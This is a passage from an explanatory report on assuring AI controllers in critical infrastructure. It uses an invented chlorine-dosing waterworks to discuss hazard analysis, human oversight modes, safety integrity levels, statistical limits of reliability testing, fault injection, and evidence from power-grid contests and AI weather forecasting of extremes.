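The second row shows why the method is useful, since an engineer listing failures could easily miss this hazard. The FMEA led to a weekly check of the probe, and staff clean it at the same time. While the probe is out of the water, it correctly reads zero chlorine, and the AI correctly responds by raising the dose. No part has failed and the technician is following instructions, but the safety requirement for a weekly check has created a new hazard.

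In the last row, both methods lead to the same requirement, but STPA shows more clearly why it is needed. Keeping the last setting can overdose the water. If the pump runs at constant speed while the flow falls by 40%, the same amount of chlorine goes into less water and the dose rises from 2.0 to 3.3 mg/l. The water still uses up 1.0 mg/l, leaving a residual of 2.3 mg/l, which is above the limit.

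Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. STPA is their own method, and for details they refer readers to presentations at MIT workshops devoted to it. Their claim is a good reason to try STPA but a weak reason to drop FMEA, which is quick and works well for pumps and probes.

Learned controllers are also hard to analyse with STPA, because analysts normally examine the logic behind each command and can't read that logic in a neural network. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) instead divide up the network's job, leaving the network whole. For a delivery drone, they separated navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. They then degrade the controller's inputs and outputs in steps, for example by adding noise to the sensors or delaying their readings, and look for the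 point where its actions become unsafe. The results include operating bounds and changes to the training.

An engineer could similarly divide the invented plant's year into quiet nights, morning peaks, storms and the days after storms, and see how late the probe's readings can arrive in each period before the doses go wrong. But Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrated the method only on a drone and say it cannot give formal guarantees.

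### Choosing the authority

With the hazards listed, the operator can decide how much authority to give the AI. That decision depends mainly on how bad the worst outcome would be, whether anyone could undo it, how long people have to step in, and how good the fallback is.

Reversibility is easy to misjudge because an action can be undone while its effects remain. A water plant can correct a chemical dose five minutes later, but it cannot take back water that people have already drunk. Damage can also build up from actions that are harmless individually. In *AI Guardrails #1*, written for the water consultancy West Yost, Bochman imagines an AI that saves a utility $2 million in electricity in a year by changing when its pumps run. Each pressure change is within limits, but together the changes wear out the pipe joints. In the second year, a main bursts and causes $100 million in damage.

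When considering the time available, the most useful measure is the total time from the start of the unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it, including the time to check the alarm, understand it, get approval, act, and confirm that the action worked. This measure comes from Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of the security risks that large general-purpose AI brings to infrastructure. They argue that operators need to know this total time, but research on detecting AI failures concentrates on accuracy.

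In the invented plant, the bad water takes 40 minutes to reach the probe. Staff then need 8 minutes to confirm the reading by hand, 7 to reach the duty manager and 10 to close the valve and check it. The total is 65 minutes, and by then the first customer has been drinking the water for five minutes. Faster staff could save a few minutes, but a second probe five minutes from the pump would save 35, reducing the total to 30. The chlorine would have had little time to react before reaching this probe, so it would catch only large errors.

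How much the AI may control should depend on the condition of its fallback, the rule-based controller. This controller works well on ordinary days and poorly in floods. When it is out of service for maintenance, the AI can hand over only to a person, and the operator could reasonably limit the AI to giving advice until the controller is back.

The four oversight modes proposed by Sharma and Pursiainen come with suggestions about when to use each.

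| Mode | Suggested use | In the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Routine operation, and tasks too fast for people, if safeguards are in place | AI sets every dose within fixed limits |
| Human on the loop | Steady running and predictive maintenance | AI sets doses, and an operator watches and can override |
| Human in the loop | Restoring service and other high-consequence decisions | An operator approves each dose before the pump receives it |
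| Human in command | Crises and disaster recovery | Managers set the limits and decide when the AI must hand over |

Writing about inspection robots for water systems, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend a human on the loop (monitoring and able to intervene) for routine work, and in the loop (approving each decision) wherever a decision affects safety or continuity of service. Applied literally to chlorine, their advice would require approval for all 288 doses a day, because every dose affects safety. At one minute each, that would take 4.8 hours. If an operator only monitored the dosing, even an attentive one couldn't see a bad dose on the probe until 40 minutes later.

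Sharma and Pursiainen expect operators to combine modes and switch between them, which works better here. If the AI set ordinary doses alone and needed approval only for unusual ones, the operator would have about 14 decisions a day, assuming 5% of doses were unusual. However, their scheme is conceptual, and they report no trials of it.

### The dispute over closed-loop control

In a closed loop, software reads a sensor and adjusts equipment with no person in between. A thermostat and the invented plant's rule-based controller both work this way. Engineers disagree about whether an AI should be allowed to do the same.

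Later in his series, Bochman argues that utilities should separate advisory AI from control systems, so that a bad recommendation cannot become a physical action without a human check. He wants a qualified person in the loop for any AI action that can affect public health or safety. He also wants physical limits that work whatever the software does, such as a maximum feed rate for chemicals. CISA's advice is milder but based on a similar worry, that a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

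The main case for allowing AI into the control loop comes from *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from the International Society of Automation. The briefing says it is not the society's official position. A working group that included ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell and Schneider sorted uses by type of AI and by how critical the controlled system is. Even in the most critical systems, the group would let machine learning other than generative AI take control "instead of the operator". Generative AI, such as a language model, could guide an operator in those systems but never act alone.

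The group's reason is that a language model's answers to the same input vary, so one test is little evidence of how it will answer next time. Conventional machine learning can be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output, so engineers can test it.

This is a good argument against letting a language model set chlorine doses, but it supports the other half of the group's position much less. A deterministic model that gets floodwater wrong will get it wrong every time, and testing reveals the error only if the tests include floodwater. The group also says that machine learning models can keep learning in use, but the original tests don't cover a model that has changed since.

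The briefing's evidence is thin as well. It says machine-learning systems already shut down nuclear reactors without an operator, but the equipment it describes is small industrial controllers running safety algorithms in software, and it doesn't explain what they learned or how. In one of its fictional examples, a wrong machine-learning forecast leads an operator to let a charging station overload a power line. Many of the group's members work for companies that sell control systems, and most suppliers already offer an AI product.

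The two sides overlap more than this suggests. Bochman writes mainly about generative AI, and he cites the briefing with approval on that subject. The briefing also lists him as a participant, so his view of language models and the briefing's are not independent. They disagree about conventional machine learning, which his rule would also cover because it applies to any AI action that affects public health.

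Sharma and Pursiainen would close the loop because people are too slow for some tasks, but conventional devices such as protective relays are also fast. An operator needs AI in the loop only when a task is too fast or too frequent for people and too complicated for written rules. Chlorine dosing of water from a changeable river might qualify, more because of the number of decisions than their speed.

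Much then depends on whether engineers can enforce limits that keep the worst outcome tolerable. The working group describes a precedent from certain extremely high-impact digital systems, where engineers put a simple, fully testable logic device around a complicated controller that they could not fully test. A guard does the same for an AI by checking each command before it reaches the pump.

Physical limits are stronger than software limits but cruder. If the invented plant's pump can deliver at most 3.0 mg/l of chlorine at normal flow, the residual can't exceed 2.0 mg/l. When the flow drops by 40%, the same pump can deliver 5.0 mg/l, which leaves a residual of 4.0 mg/l. A maximum feed rate also doesn't protect against too little chlorine.

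For the invented plant, it would be reasonable to have the AI only give advice for a period that includes some storms, and then let it control the dose directly within a narrow band. It could set any dose within 10% of the one the rule-based controller would choose, but it would need approval to go further and could not change the band. On an ordinary day, when the rule-based dose is 2.0 mg/l, the worst command the AI could give without approval would leave a residual of 0.8 or 1.2 mg/l, well inside the limits.

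This band can hold the dose too low during a flood. Suppose the muddy water uses up 1.8 mg/l of chlorine, but the rule-based controller is still dosing 2.0 mg/l because the change hasn't reached the probe. The AI correctly calculates a dose of 2.8 mg/l, but the band limits it to 2.2. That leaves a residual of 0.4 mg/l, and the water is under-chlorinated until an operator approves the higher dose. Letting the AI go up to 40% above the rule-based dose but only 10% below it would fix this, because it could then deliver the full 2.8 mg/l. If it gave the same dose by mistake on an ordinary day, the residual would be 1.8 mg/l, which is still within the limit.

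## Setting a failure target and working out what tests can prove

Even an AI with tightly limited authority will sometimes be wrong. The operator has to decide what error rate is acceptable and then find out whether the AI meets it, and can't rely on a supplier's accuracy figure for either.

In the invented dosing example, suppose the supplier reports that 99.9% of doses fall within 10% of what an expert would choose. The AI sets 105,120 doses a year, so about 105 fall outside that range. Many of these errors may be harmless. On an ordinary day, when the right dose is 2.0 mg/l, a dose of 1.7 mg/l counts as an error but leaves a residual of 0.7 mg/l, which is within the limits. The residual drops below 0.5 mg/l only if the dose is under 1.5 mg/l.

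The timing of the errors also matters. If the 105 errors are spread evenly over the year, one wrong five-minute dose goes into the pipe every three and a half days. If they all come in a row during a flood, the works sends out wrongly dosed water for 8 hours and 45 minutes.

A useful target therefore limits the number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. A dangerous failure here is any unbroken run of doses that would put the water outside its limits, whether the run lasts five minutes or nine hours. An operator who can accept one failure in 20 years at a single works needs a rate below 1 in 175,200 hours, or about 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the company has 50 such works and wants no more than one failure in 20 years across all of them, the rate at each works must be 50 times lower.

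Very low targets are often reasonable for the same reason. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

### The safety integrity levels

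The standard IEC 61508 groups targets like these into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* gives the bands below. The last column applies to functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of dangerous failure per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
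| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The target for the single works is in the SIL 1 band, and that for each of the 50 works is in SIL 2. Ordinary process control is usually outside the standard's scope, but *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) includes control functions that run continuously if safety depends on them. Chlorine dosing arguably qualifies. Even SIL 1 is demanding for an AI that makes 12 decisions an hour. If every wrong dose were dangerous and occurred on its own, the AI would have to be right 99.99992% of the time.

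These bands come from the 2010 edition, which is still current. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the likely date for the third edition. IEC's draft of that edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest rate anyone may claim for a single complex system. It also sorts AI software into three classes. The draft covers the first class, and the second only with extra requirements from a companion document. For the third, it applies SILs only to the hardware that runs the software.

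Lundteigen and Rausand present the bands as measures for random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. A wrong dose for floodwater is a *systematic* failure, meaning it comes from the design and will recur whenever the same conditions do. The IEC accepts that it is generally impossible to put a probability on systematic failures, but lets a manufacturer that has met all the standard's requirements claim to have met the target.

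Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that if a safety function must meet a numerical target and software performs part of that function, the software has a target too, and someone should show that the software meets it. They know of very few cases in which anyone has done so.

### How long a test has to run

The usual way to show that a system meets its failure target is to run it and count failures. If every decision has the same chance *p* of leading to a dangerous failure and the AI makes *K* decisions an hour, the chance of no dangerous failure in *T* hours is (1 − p)^(KT). For small *p* this is almost exactly e^(−rT), where *r* = *Kp* is the failure rate per hour.

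Now suppose the test ends with no failures. The tester wants to rule out any rate of *r* or higher, and can do so with 95% confidence if an AI with rate *r* would have had at most a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and T ≈ 3/r

For 99% confidence, the 3.0 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the hours for the upper limit of each SIL. The same formula gives the first row below.

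| Rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours (95%) | Duration (95%) | Duration (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 125 days | 192 days |
| 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 53 years |
| 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 3 million | 342 years | 525 years |
| 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 5,300 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 53,000 years |

A waterworks could manage the first row. It could not manage any of the others by running one AI at one site.

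The test can also reject systems that meet the limit. An AI that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 hours without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows has a 74% chance. The supplier needs a large margin to be fairly sure of passing.

If one failure occurs, the tester uses the probability of seeing at most one, which is e^(−rT)(1 + rT). Setting this to 0.05 gives rT ≈ 4.7, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3.0/T to 4.7/T. After 3,000 hours with one failure, the tester can rule out only rates above about one in 630 hours. Restoring the bound of one in 1,000 hours takes about 4,740 hours of testing in total, which adds 73 days.

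That extension must be planned from the start. An AI with a failure rate of exactly one per thousand hours has a 5% chance of passing the original test and a further 2.6% chance of passing the extended one, so the total chance of accepting it is 7.6%.

A simulator seems to offer a way to shorten the testing. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that engineers can test a slow system much faster than real time. The dosing AI is slow because it makes a decision only every five minutes. It would make 36 million decisions in three million hours of operation. If each took a tenth of a second to simulate, a computer could run them all in six weeks instead of 342 years.

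But a person or another program has to judge whether each of the 36 million doses was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than running the software. The simulator also needs 342 years of river data. If the works has only ten years of records, the test will repeat them about 34 times and won't show how the AI handles a flood that isn't in them.

### Whether the assumptions hold at a waterworks

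The calculation depends on test conditions matching those in service. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs be identical, because even a very similar mix may not be enough. For example, a particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its job. The supplier's operating records will probably not include that combination. If it occurs occasionally at a new site, the software will fail there even if it has never failed before.

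In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

The obvious mismatch for the dosing AI is the weather, since a 125-day test from May to early September might include no floods. Even a test with a typical mix of weather would provide little evidence about them. If the river is in flood 2% of the time, 3,000 hours of testing include 60 hours of flood, and 60 hours without a failure rule out only rates above one failure per 20 hours of flooding. The failure rate is unlikely to be constant across weather conditions, so the average hides the rate during floods, which matters most.

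Those 60 hours are also not separate pieces of evidence. If the AI handles the first hour of a flood well, it will probably handle the second well too, because the water is much the same. Counting floods makes more sense, using the per-demand version of the formula. To show with 95% confidence that the AI fails in fewer than one flood in ten, the works needs about 30 floods without a failure, which takes ten years at three floods a year.

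Testers must also notice every failure. If the probe and the hand tests would catch only half of the dangerous failures, 3,000 hours with no detected failures support a claim of one failure per 500 hours instead of one per 1,000.

### What an update does to the evidence

Operating hours count as evidence only for the version that ran them, since retraining can change responses that were safe before. An AI retrained every 30 days accumulates at most 720 hours per version. Live operation alone can therefore never show that it fails less often than about once in 240 hours (ten days), however many years the AI has been running.

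Littlewood and Strigini analyse the same problem in ordinary software, where a programmer fixes the fault behind each failure. Most statistical models of this process assume that fixes work, but a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the original. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

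Test evidence from an earlier version of a model still has some value, since two versions trained on nearly the same data probably behave alike in most conditions. But Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, so nobody can calculate how much of that evidence applies to the new version.

Even perfect fixes bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In test data from a military-style command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

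### The case that very low rates are beyond testing

Butler and Finelli conclude from this arithmetic that nobody can demonstrate the reliability of life-critical software by experiment. A system that just meets a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

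Engineers had hoped to avoid such tests by using redundancy. If three teams separately write the same program, and each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, two versions would be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs, provided they fail independently. Testers could then measure each version's failure rate and calculate how often two would fail together.

Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities underestimates the chance that they fail together if they tend to go wrong on the same inputs, and experiments suggest that they do. Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program, ran them on a million inputs, and found far more simultaneous errors than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail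 on it too. At the invented works, a flood is hard for both the AI and its rule-based fallback.

Testing can't justify the assumption that versions fail independently, either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took that as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

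*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4, even though the standard also recognises that such testing is very difficult at that level. Ladkin and Littlewood call the standard's annex on evidence from past operation sparse and sometimes misleading, and IEC has revised it for the third edition.

These arguments apply to very low failure rates. A careful operator can still test a more modest claim, such as one failure per thousand hours.

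### Starting from a prior belief

Littlewood and Strigini prefer Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor states a belief about the failure rate before the test and updates it with the results. If the assessor starts with a particular kind of complete ignorance, the chance that a system will run for another *t* hours without failure after *T* failure-free hours is T/(T + t). After 3,000 failure-free hours, the system has a 50% chance of running for another 3,000 without failure, but only about a 26% chance of lasting a further year.

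An assessor who starts with a stronger belief in a system's reliability can claim more after testing, but the extra comes mainly from that belief. In the simplest version of the model, the median time to failure after a test with no failures is the assessor's prior median plus the length of the test. To claim a median of a million hours after testing for 1,000 hours, the assessor must already have believed it was 999,000 hours.

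*Conservative Bayesian inference* is meant to draw stronger conclusions from the test without requiring a complete prior belief. The assessor states only the part of that belief they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about the rest. Ladkin and Littlewood mention 2013 work of this kind by Strigini and Povyakalo, which combined operating history with evidence that the software contained no faults.

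The method is easy to try on the dosing AI. Let *q* be the assessor's probability that the AI has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, let *u* be the chance that it would still pass a test of *T* hours. After a clean test, the chance of getting through another *T* hours is

(q + (1 − q)u²) / (q + (1 − q)u)

The assessor doesn't know *u*, and so uses the value that makes the result smallest. For *T* = 3,000 hours:

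| Belief that the AI has no dangerous fault | Guaranteed chance of 3,000 clean hours, before the test | After a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 10% | 48% |

In the first row, the worst case is an AI that fails about once every 4,200 hours. Such an AI could pass the test and still cause trouble soon afterwards.

The gain is real, but the answer is only as reliable as the figure in the first column. Littlewood and Strigini show how hard it is to justify such a figure from a supplier's record. If all of the supplier's *n* previous products succeeded, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier products that are as similar as the formula assumes and are known to have no dangerous faults. Finding out whether they have such faults would take years of operation.

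It is also doubtful that anyone should be 90% sure a learned model has no dangerous fault when its designers couldn't fully specify what it should do. A weaker, more believable claim is that the AI fails less than once in 100,000 hours. If the assessor is 90% sure of that, a clean test still guarantees at least a 94% chance of another 3,000 clean hours. Evidence for the claim would have to come from outside the test, and the safety case should explain how it was weighed against the test results.

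Littlewood and Strigini's solution is to design the plant so that no single piece of software needs a very low failure rate. They cite British nuclear guidance, then in draft, that engineers should never assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. The invented works could take the same approach. Tests might show that its AI fails dangerously once per thousand hours. That is far more often than the target of once in 20 years, but the works would still meet the target if a separate guard stopped all but one in 200 of the dangerous commands, including those the AI gives during floods.

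## Testing under extreme conditions and proving limits on outputs

Months of ordinary operation are weak evidence of how a system will handle floods, because few floods occur during the test. Engineers therefore create difficult conditions, first where a wrong dose can't reach anyone and later at the plant.

### From old records to live control

CISA advises operators to test AI first on equipment built for testing, where crude tests allow quick changes, then on more realistic systems that are still separate from production, and only then to put it into the live plant. The sequence has five stages if operators also replay old records at the start and, just before live use, run a trial in which the AI has no control.

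A replay feeds the AI old readings and compares its answers with what an expert would have chosen. In the invented dosing example, ten years of records hold about a million five-minute readings, so a replay takes little effort and covers many conditions. Developers have to keep whole floods out of the training data and use them for the replay. If they instead set aside a random tenth of the readings, the AI will have trained on readings from five minutes before and after most test cases, and it will score well because it has practically memorised the flood.

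A replay can't show what the AI's own doses would do, because the records contain only the results of the old ones. Suppose the dose is 2.0 mg/l and the probe reads 0.9 mg/l, which is 0.1 below the target. The AI adds 0.1 to the dose, a sensible response that would pass a replay test. But in the plant, the probe would keep reading 0.9 for the 40 minutes the newly dosed water takes to reach it. An AI that corrects the full error every five minutes would add 0.1 eight times. When the extra chlorine reached the probe, the AI would start cutting the dose and again continue for too long. After 65 minutes the water leaving the pump would have a residual of 0.2 mg/l, and after 75 minutes the dose would be zero.

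Simulation can reveal unstable dosing in a couple of seconds, because a simulator calculates how the water responds to each dose. It can't reveal problems caused by anything its developers left out. For example, they might fix the water's travel time to the probe at 40 minutes, when it actually rises to 67 minutes as the flow drops by 40% at night. An AI whose dosing was stable in the simulator might then swing between too much and too little in the plant.

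In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real controller and network to a simulated plant. This finds faults in how the parts work together, such as a controller rejecting every command as expired because a server's clock is 11 minutes slow. These tests usually run in real time, but CISA suggests using virtual controllers to speed them up when the physical effects don't need modelling. It also suggests asking vendors whether their own tests depended on a particular operating system version or protocol.

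The AI can then run beside the live system without controlling it, which engineers call shadow running. It receives real readings, but its doses go to a log instead of the pump. Engineers can see how it handles gaps in the data, a probe that is out for cleaning and this year's weather. Whenever its dose differs from the existing controller's by more than a set amount, such as 10%, someone works out which was right. Shadow running has the same limitation as a replay. The AI's doses don't affect the water, so the swing described above would never develop.

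Only limited live use shows how the AI's doses affect real water and how staff behave around it. The works might let the AI control one of several pumps, on weekdays, within a narrow band. CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and the works should set them before this stage begins.

### Building a stress test

*Fault injection* means deliberately creating faults to see how a system responds. The table gives one method for each main kind of disturbance at the invented works.

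| Disturbance | How to create it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Rare weather | Make the worst recorded flood half as muddy again; combine very cold water with very muddy water | Doses that stop rising once readings pass the recorded maximum |
| Equipment outage | Stop one of two pumps | Commands that the remaining pump can't deliver |
| Missing reading | Delete the probe's value | Software that fills the gap with zero, which looks like untreated water and drives the dose up |
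| Frozen reading | Hold the probe at one value | Minutes until an alarm, compared with minutes until the water is out of limits |
| Delayed messages | Deliver readings 5, 15 and 30 minutes late | The delay at which the dose starts to swing |
| Manipulated inputs | Search by computer for small, plausible changes to readings that move the dose furthest | The worst residual an attacker could cause without an alarm |

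Disturbances often arrive together. A storm can cause a flood that fouls the probe just when the AI most needs it, and may also cut the power to a pump. If each of the six disturbances can be absent or present at one of three strengths, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. A simulated day contains 288 decisions. At a tenth of a second per decision, it takes about 29 seconds to run, so a computer could run all the combinations in 33 hours. On real hardware, at one day per combination, they would take over 11 years. Even the 135 combinations of exactly two disturbances would take four and a half months. Simulation is therefore the sensible place to search for problems, with only the worst few dozen cases repeated on the hardware.

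*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) gives a similar list for other fields. It proposes testing AI agents on power grids against rare events and failures of the software that calculates power flows, and drones against worn sensors, jitter and lost data packets. It also describes a shared test harness, so far only proposed, with a module for each field, which would let researchers compare how much risk gets past each field's safety filter.

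Rare weather is the hardest condition to create realistically, since multiplying a past flood by 1.5 may produce a physically impossible one. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) use a weather model to find small changes to a real storm's starting conditions that make the outcome much worse. They changed Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012. The altered storm was stronger than Sandy, with a central pressure over 20 hectopascals (hPa) lower. They found similar storms for four other hurricanes. The results are only as plausible as the weather model that produced them, so an engineer should run them through a different model before relying on them.

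### What the grid-control contests have found

Power-grid researchers have used fault injection on AI controllers for years, publicly and under common rules. RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, organises contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, which began in 2019. Each entrant's program controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps, mostly by changing connections inside substations to send power along different lines. The contests' simulator, Grid2Op, calculates the power flows and the heat limit of every line. A run ends early if unresolved overloads make the grid collapse, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes.

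The contest grids grew from 20 lines and 5 generators in 2019 to 59 lines and 22 generators in 2020, according to the organisers' *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025) reports that the 2022 grid had 118 substations, 186 lines and over 70,000 possible switching actions. All of these grids are synthetic. Artelys, a company that says its program topped the 2023 leaderboard, calls the contest grid "synthetic, yet representative" in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024).

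One track of the 2020 contest included an "opponent", a program that disconnected heavily loaded lines at random. Another used patterns of generation and demand that entrants hadn't seen. The winning team came from the technology company Baidu and had no expertise in power systems, according to the organisers' *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021). But learning alone was rarely enough. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) notes that four of the top five entries on each track combined machine learning with a simulator for trying out actions, and the other used only rules.

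Simple methods also did well on the larger grid. A program based on AlphaZero, a method developed for board games, won in 2022, but a brute-force search came second. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the runners-up had also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, but could not get better results with it. Operators offered a learned controller should therefore ask how it compares with a search through likely actions, which is far easier to check.

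In the newest results, reported in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), a program inspired by AlphaZero reached a peak survival score of 98.43% on a 14-substation grid, the kind used in the first contest. A reinforcement-learning program trained on gradually harder tasks scored 51.2%. The paper describes the benchmark as effectively solved, but success on a grid this small is little evidence about performance on one with thousands of substations.

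*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports 100 test runs, each lasting up to three weeks of simulated time. With no intervention, the grid stayed up for an average of 5.5 days. A standard reinforcement-learning program averaged 13.5 days and completed 37 of the runs. Two simpler, more readable models trained to copy it did better, averaging 16.4 days and completing 59 runs. The grid still collapsed in the other 41. A grid that fails within a week if left alone is probably under much more stress than a real one, so the 41% failure rate should not be taken as a forecast of real blackouts.

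In one scenario, all four controllers failed at about the same time, which is more useful for an engineer to know than the average. The paper suggests that this case may need a wider choice of actions or longer planning. If so, more training of the same kind wouldn't help. The simulator also allows temporary overloads, so a controller can score highly while briefly running lines beyond their limits.

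Survival is a crude measure. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) adds a program that disturbs the grid controller's environment and compares the controller's score at each step with its score in an undisturbed run. The area between the two score curves measures the loss, much as the shortfall from normal service, added up over time, measures the harm of an outage. Such tests mostly involve one controller in charge of the whole grid, but control of real grids is often divided. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for several learned controllers that share a grid.

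*FLARE* (2026) describes a comparable test of five language models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, which had to restore power on local distribution lines using incomplete or faulty information. A guard checked each proposed action before the simulator applied it and rejected 15,706, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe. No unsafe action got through. Changes to the grid's layout, loading and share of local generation had no consistent effect on performance, but according to the paper, this does not prove that the models are robust to other changes.

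This is strong evidence that these models need a guard, but it is weaker evidence that a guard would be enough. In a simulation, the guard can be given the grid's exact condition and can use the same equations that determine the outcome. A guard on a real line has to rely on sensors, which the storm may also have damaged.

### Weather beyond the training data

Weather forecasting offers a clean test of whether AI can handle events more extreme than any in its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa. This cut a quarter of the data, including roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. To check whether any loss of skill came simply from having less data,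 they trained another version with a random quarter removed but all the strong cyclones left in.

The next test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressures fell below 970 hPa. The version trained on all the data and the version trained with a random quarter removed both forecast the storms' development fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. If a storm was already stronger than any in its training data when the forecast began, this version forecast that the storm would weaken. It gave no warning of these errors and was as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, so an operator who accepted a model on its average score could not have told them apart.

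More encouragingly, when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data only for the western Pacific, the model still forecast strong ones there, apparently because it had learned from those in the Atlantic. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as the model trained on all the data.

Instead of removing data, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 in which a place broke its record for that month, including 162,751 cases of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind. Overall, most of the AI models beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on temperature, and all of them beat it on wind. In the record-breaking cases, HRES was better at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which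 the record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft limit.

Two replies from October 2026 dispute this interpretation. They point out that the AI models in the comparison each gave a single forecast, and that their training led them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 42 °C, and tomorrow has an 80% chance of reaching 38 °C and a 20% chance of reaching 43 °C. The average is 39 °C. If the record falls, that forecast is four degrees too low, even though the model weighted the two outcomes correctly. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it sometimes forecasts 43 °C. Comparing forecasts only on days when records fell will therefore always favour HRES.

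Comparing ensembles, which give a range of outcomes, is fairer. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared ensemble forecasts of record heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9% to 16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. An operator who worries mainly about missed heatwaves could therefore get much of the benefit of switching to the AI model by applying that correction instead.

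*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on record cold and wind as well as heat. For two-day forecasts of record heat, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based one on a measure that counts both missed records and false alarms. At ten days, the advantage shrank to between 2% and 10%. Results for wind were mixed, and one small AI model was 29% worse at two days. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's two-day improvement on heat came from cases in which no record fell, so it gave fewer false alarms but was hardly better when record heat did occur.

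The choice of reference data can change which model performs best. Both of the usual references combine observations with a physics-based model, so neither is a direct record of thermometer readings. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on temperature records against one reference, but HRES had the smallest errors against the other. Wessel and colleagues confirmed their heat results against weather station data. For wind, HRES kept its advantage on observed records with either reference. There are also few of the most extreme cases to test on. Heat records here are kept separately for each place and calendar month, and in 2022 only 28 cases exceeded the previous record by more than twice the standard deviation of that month's maximum across years.
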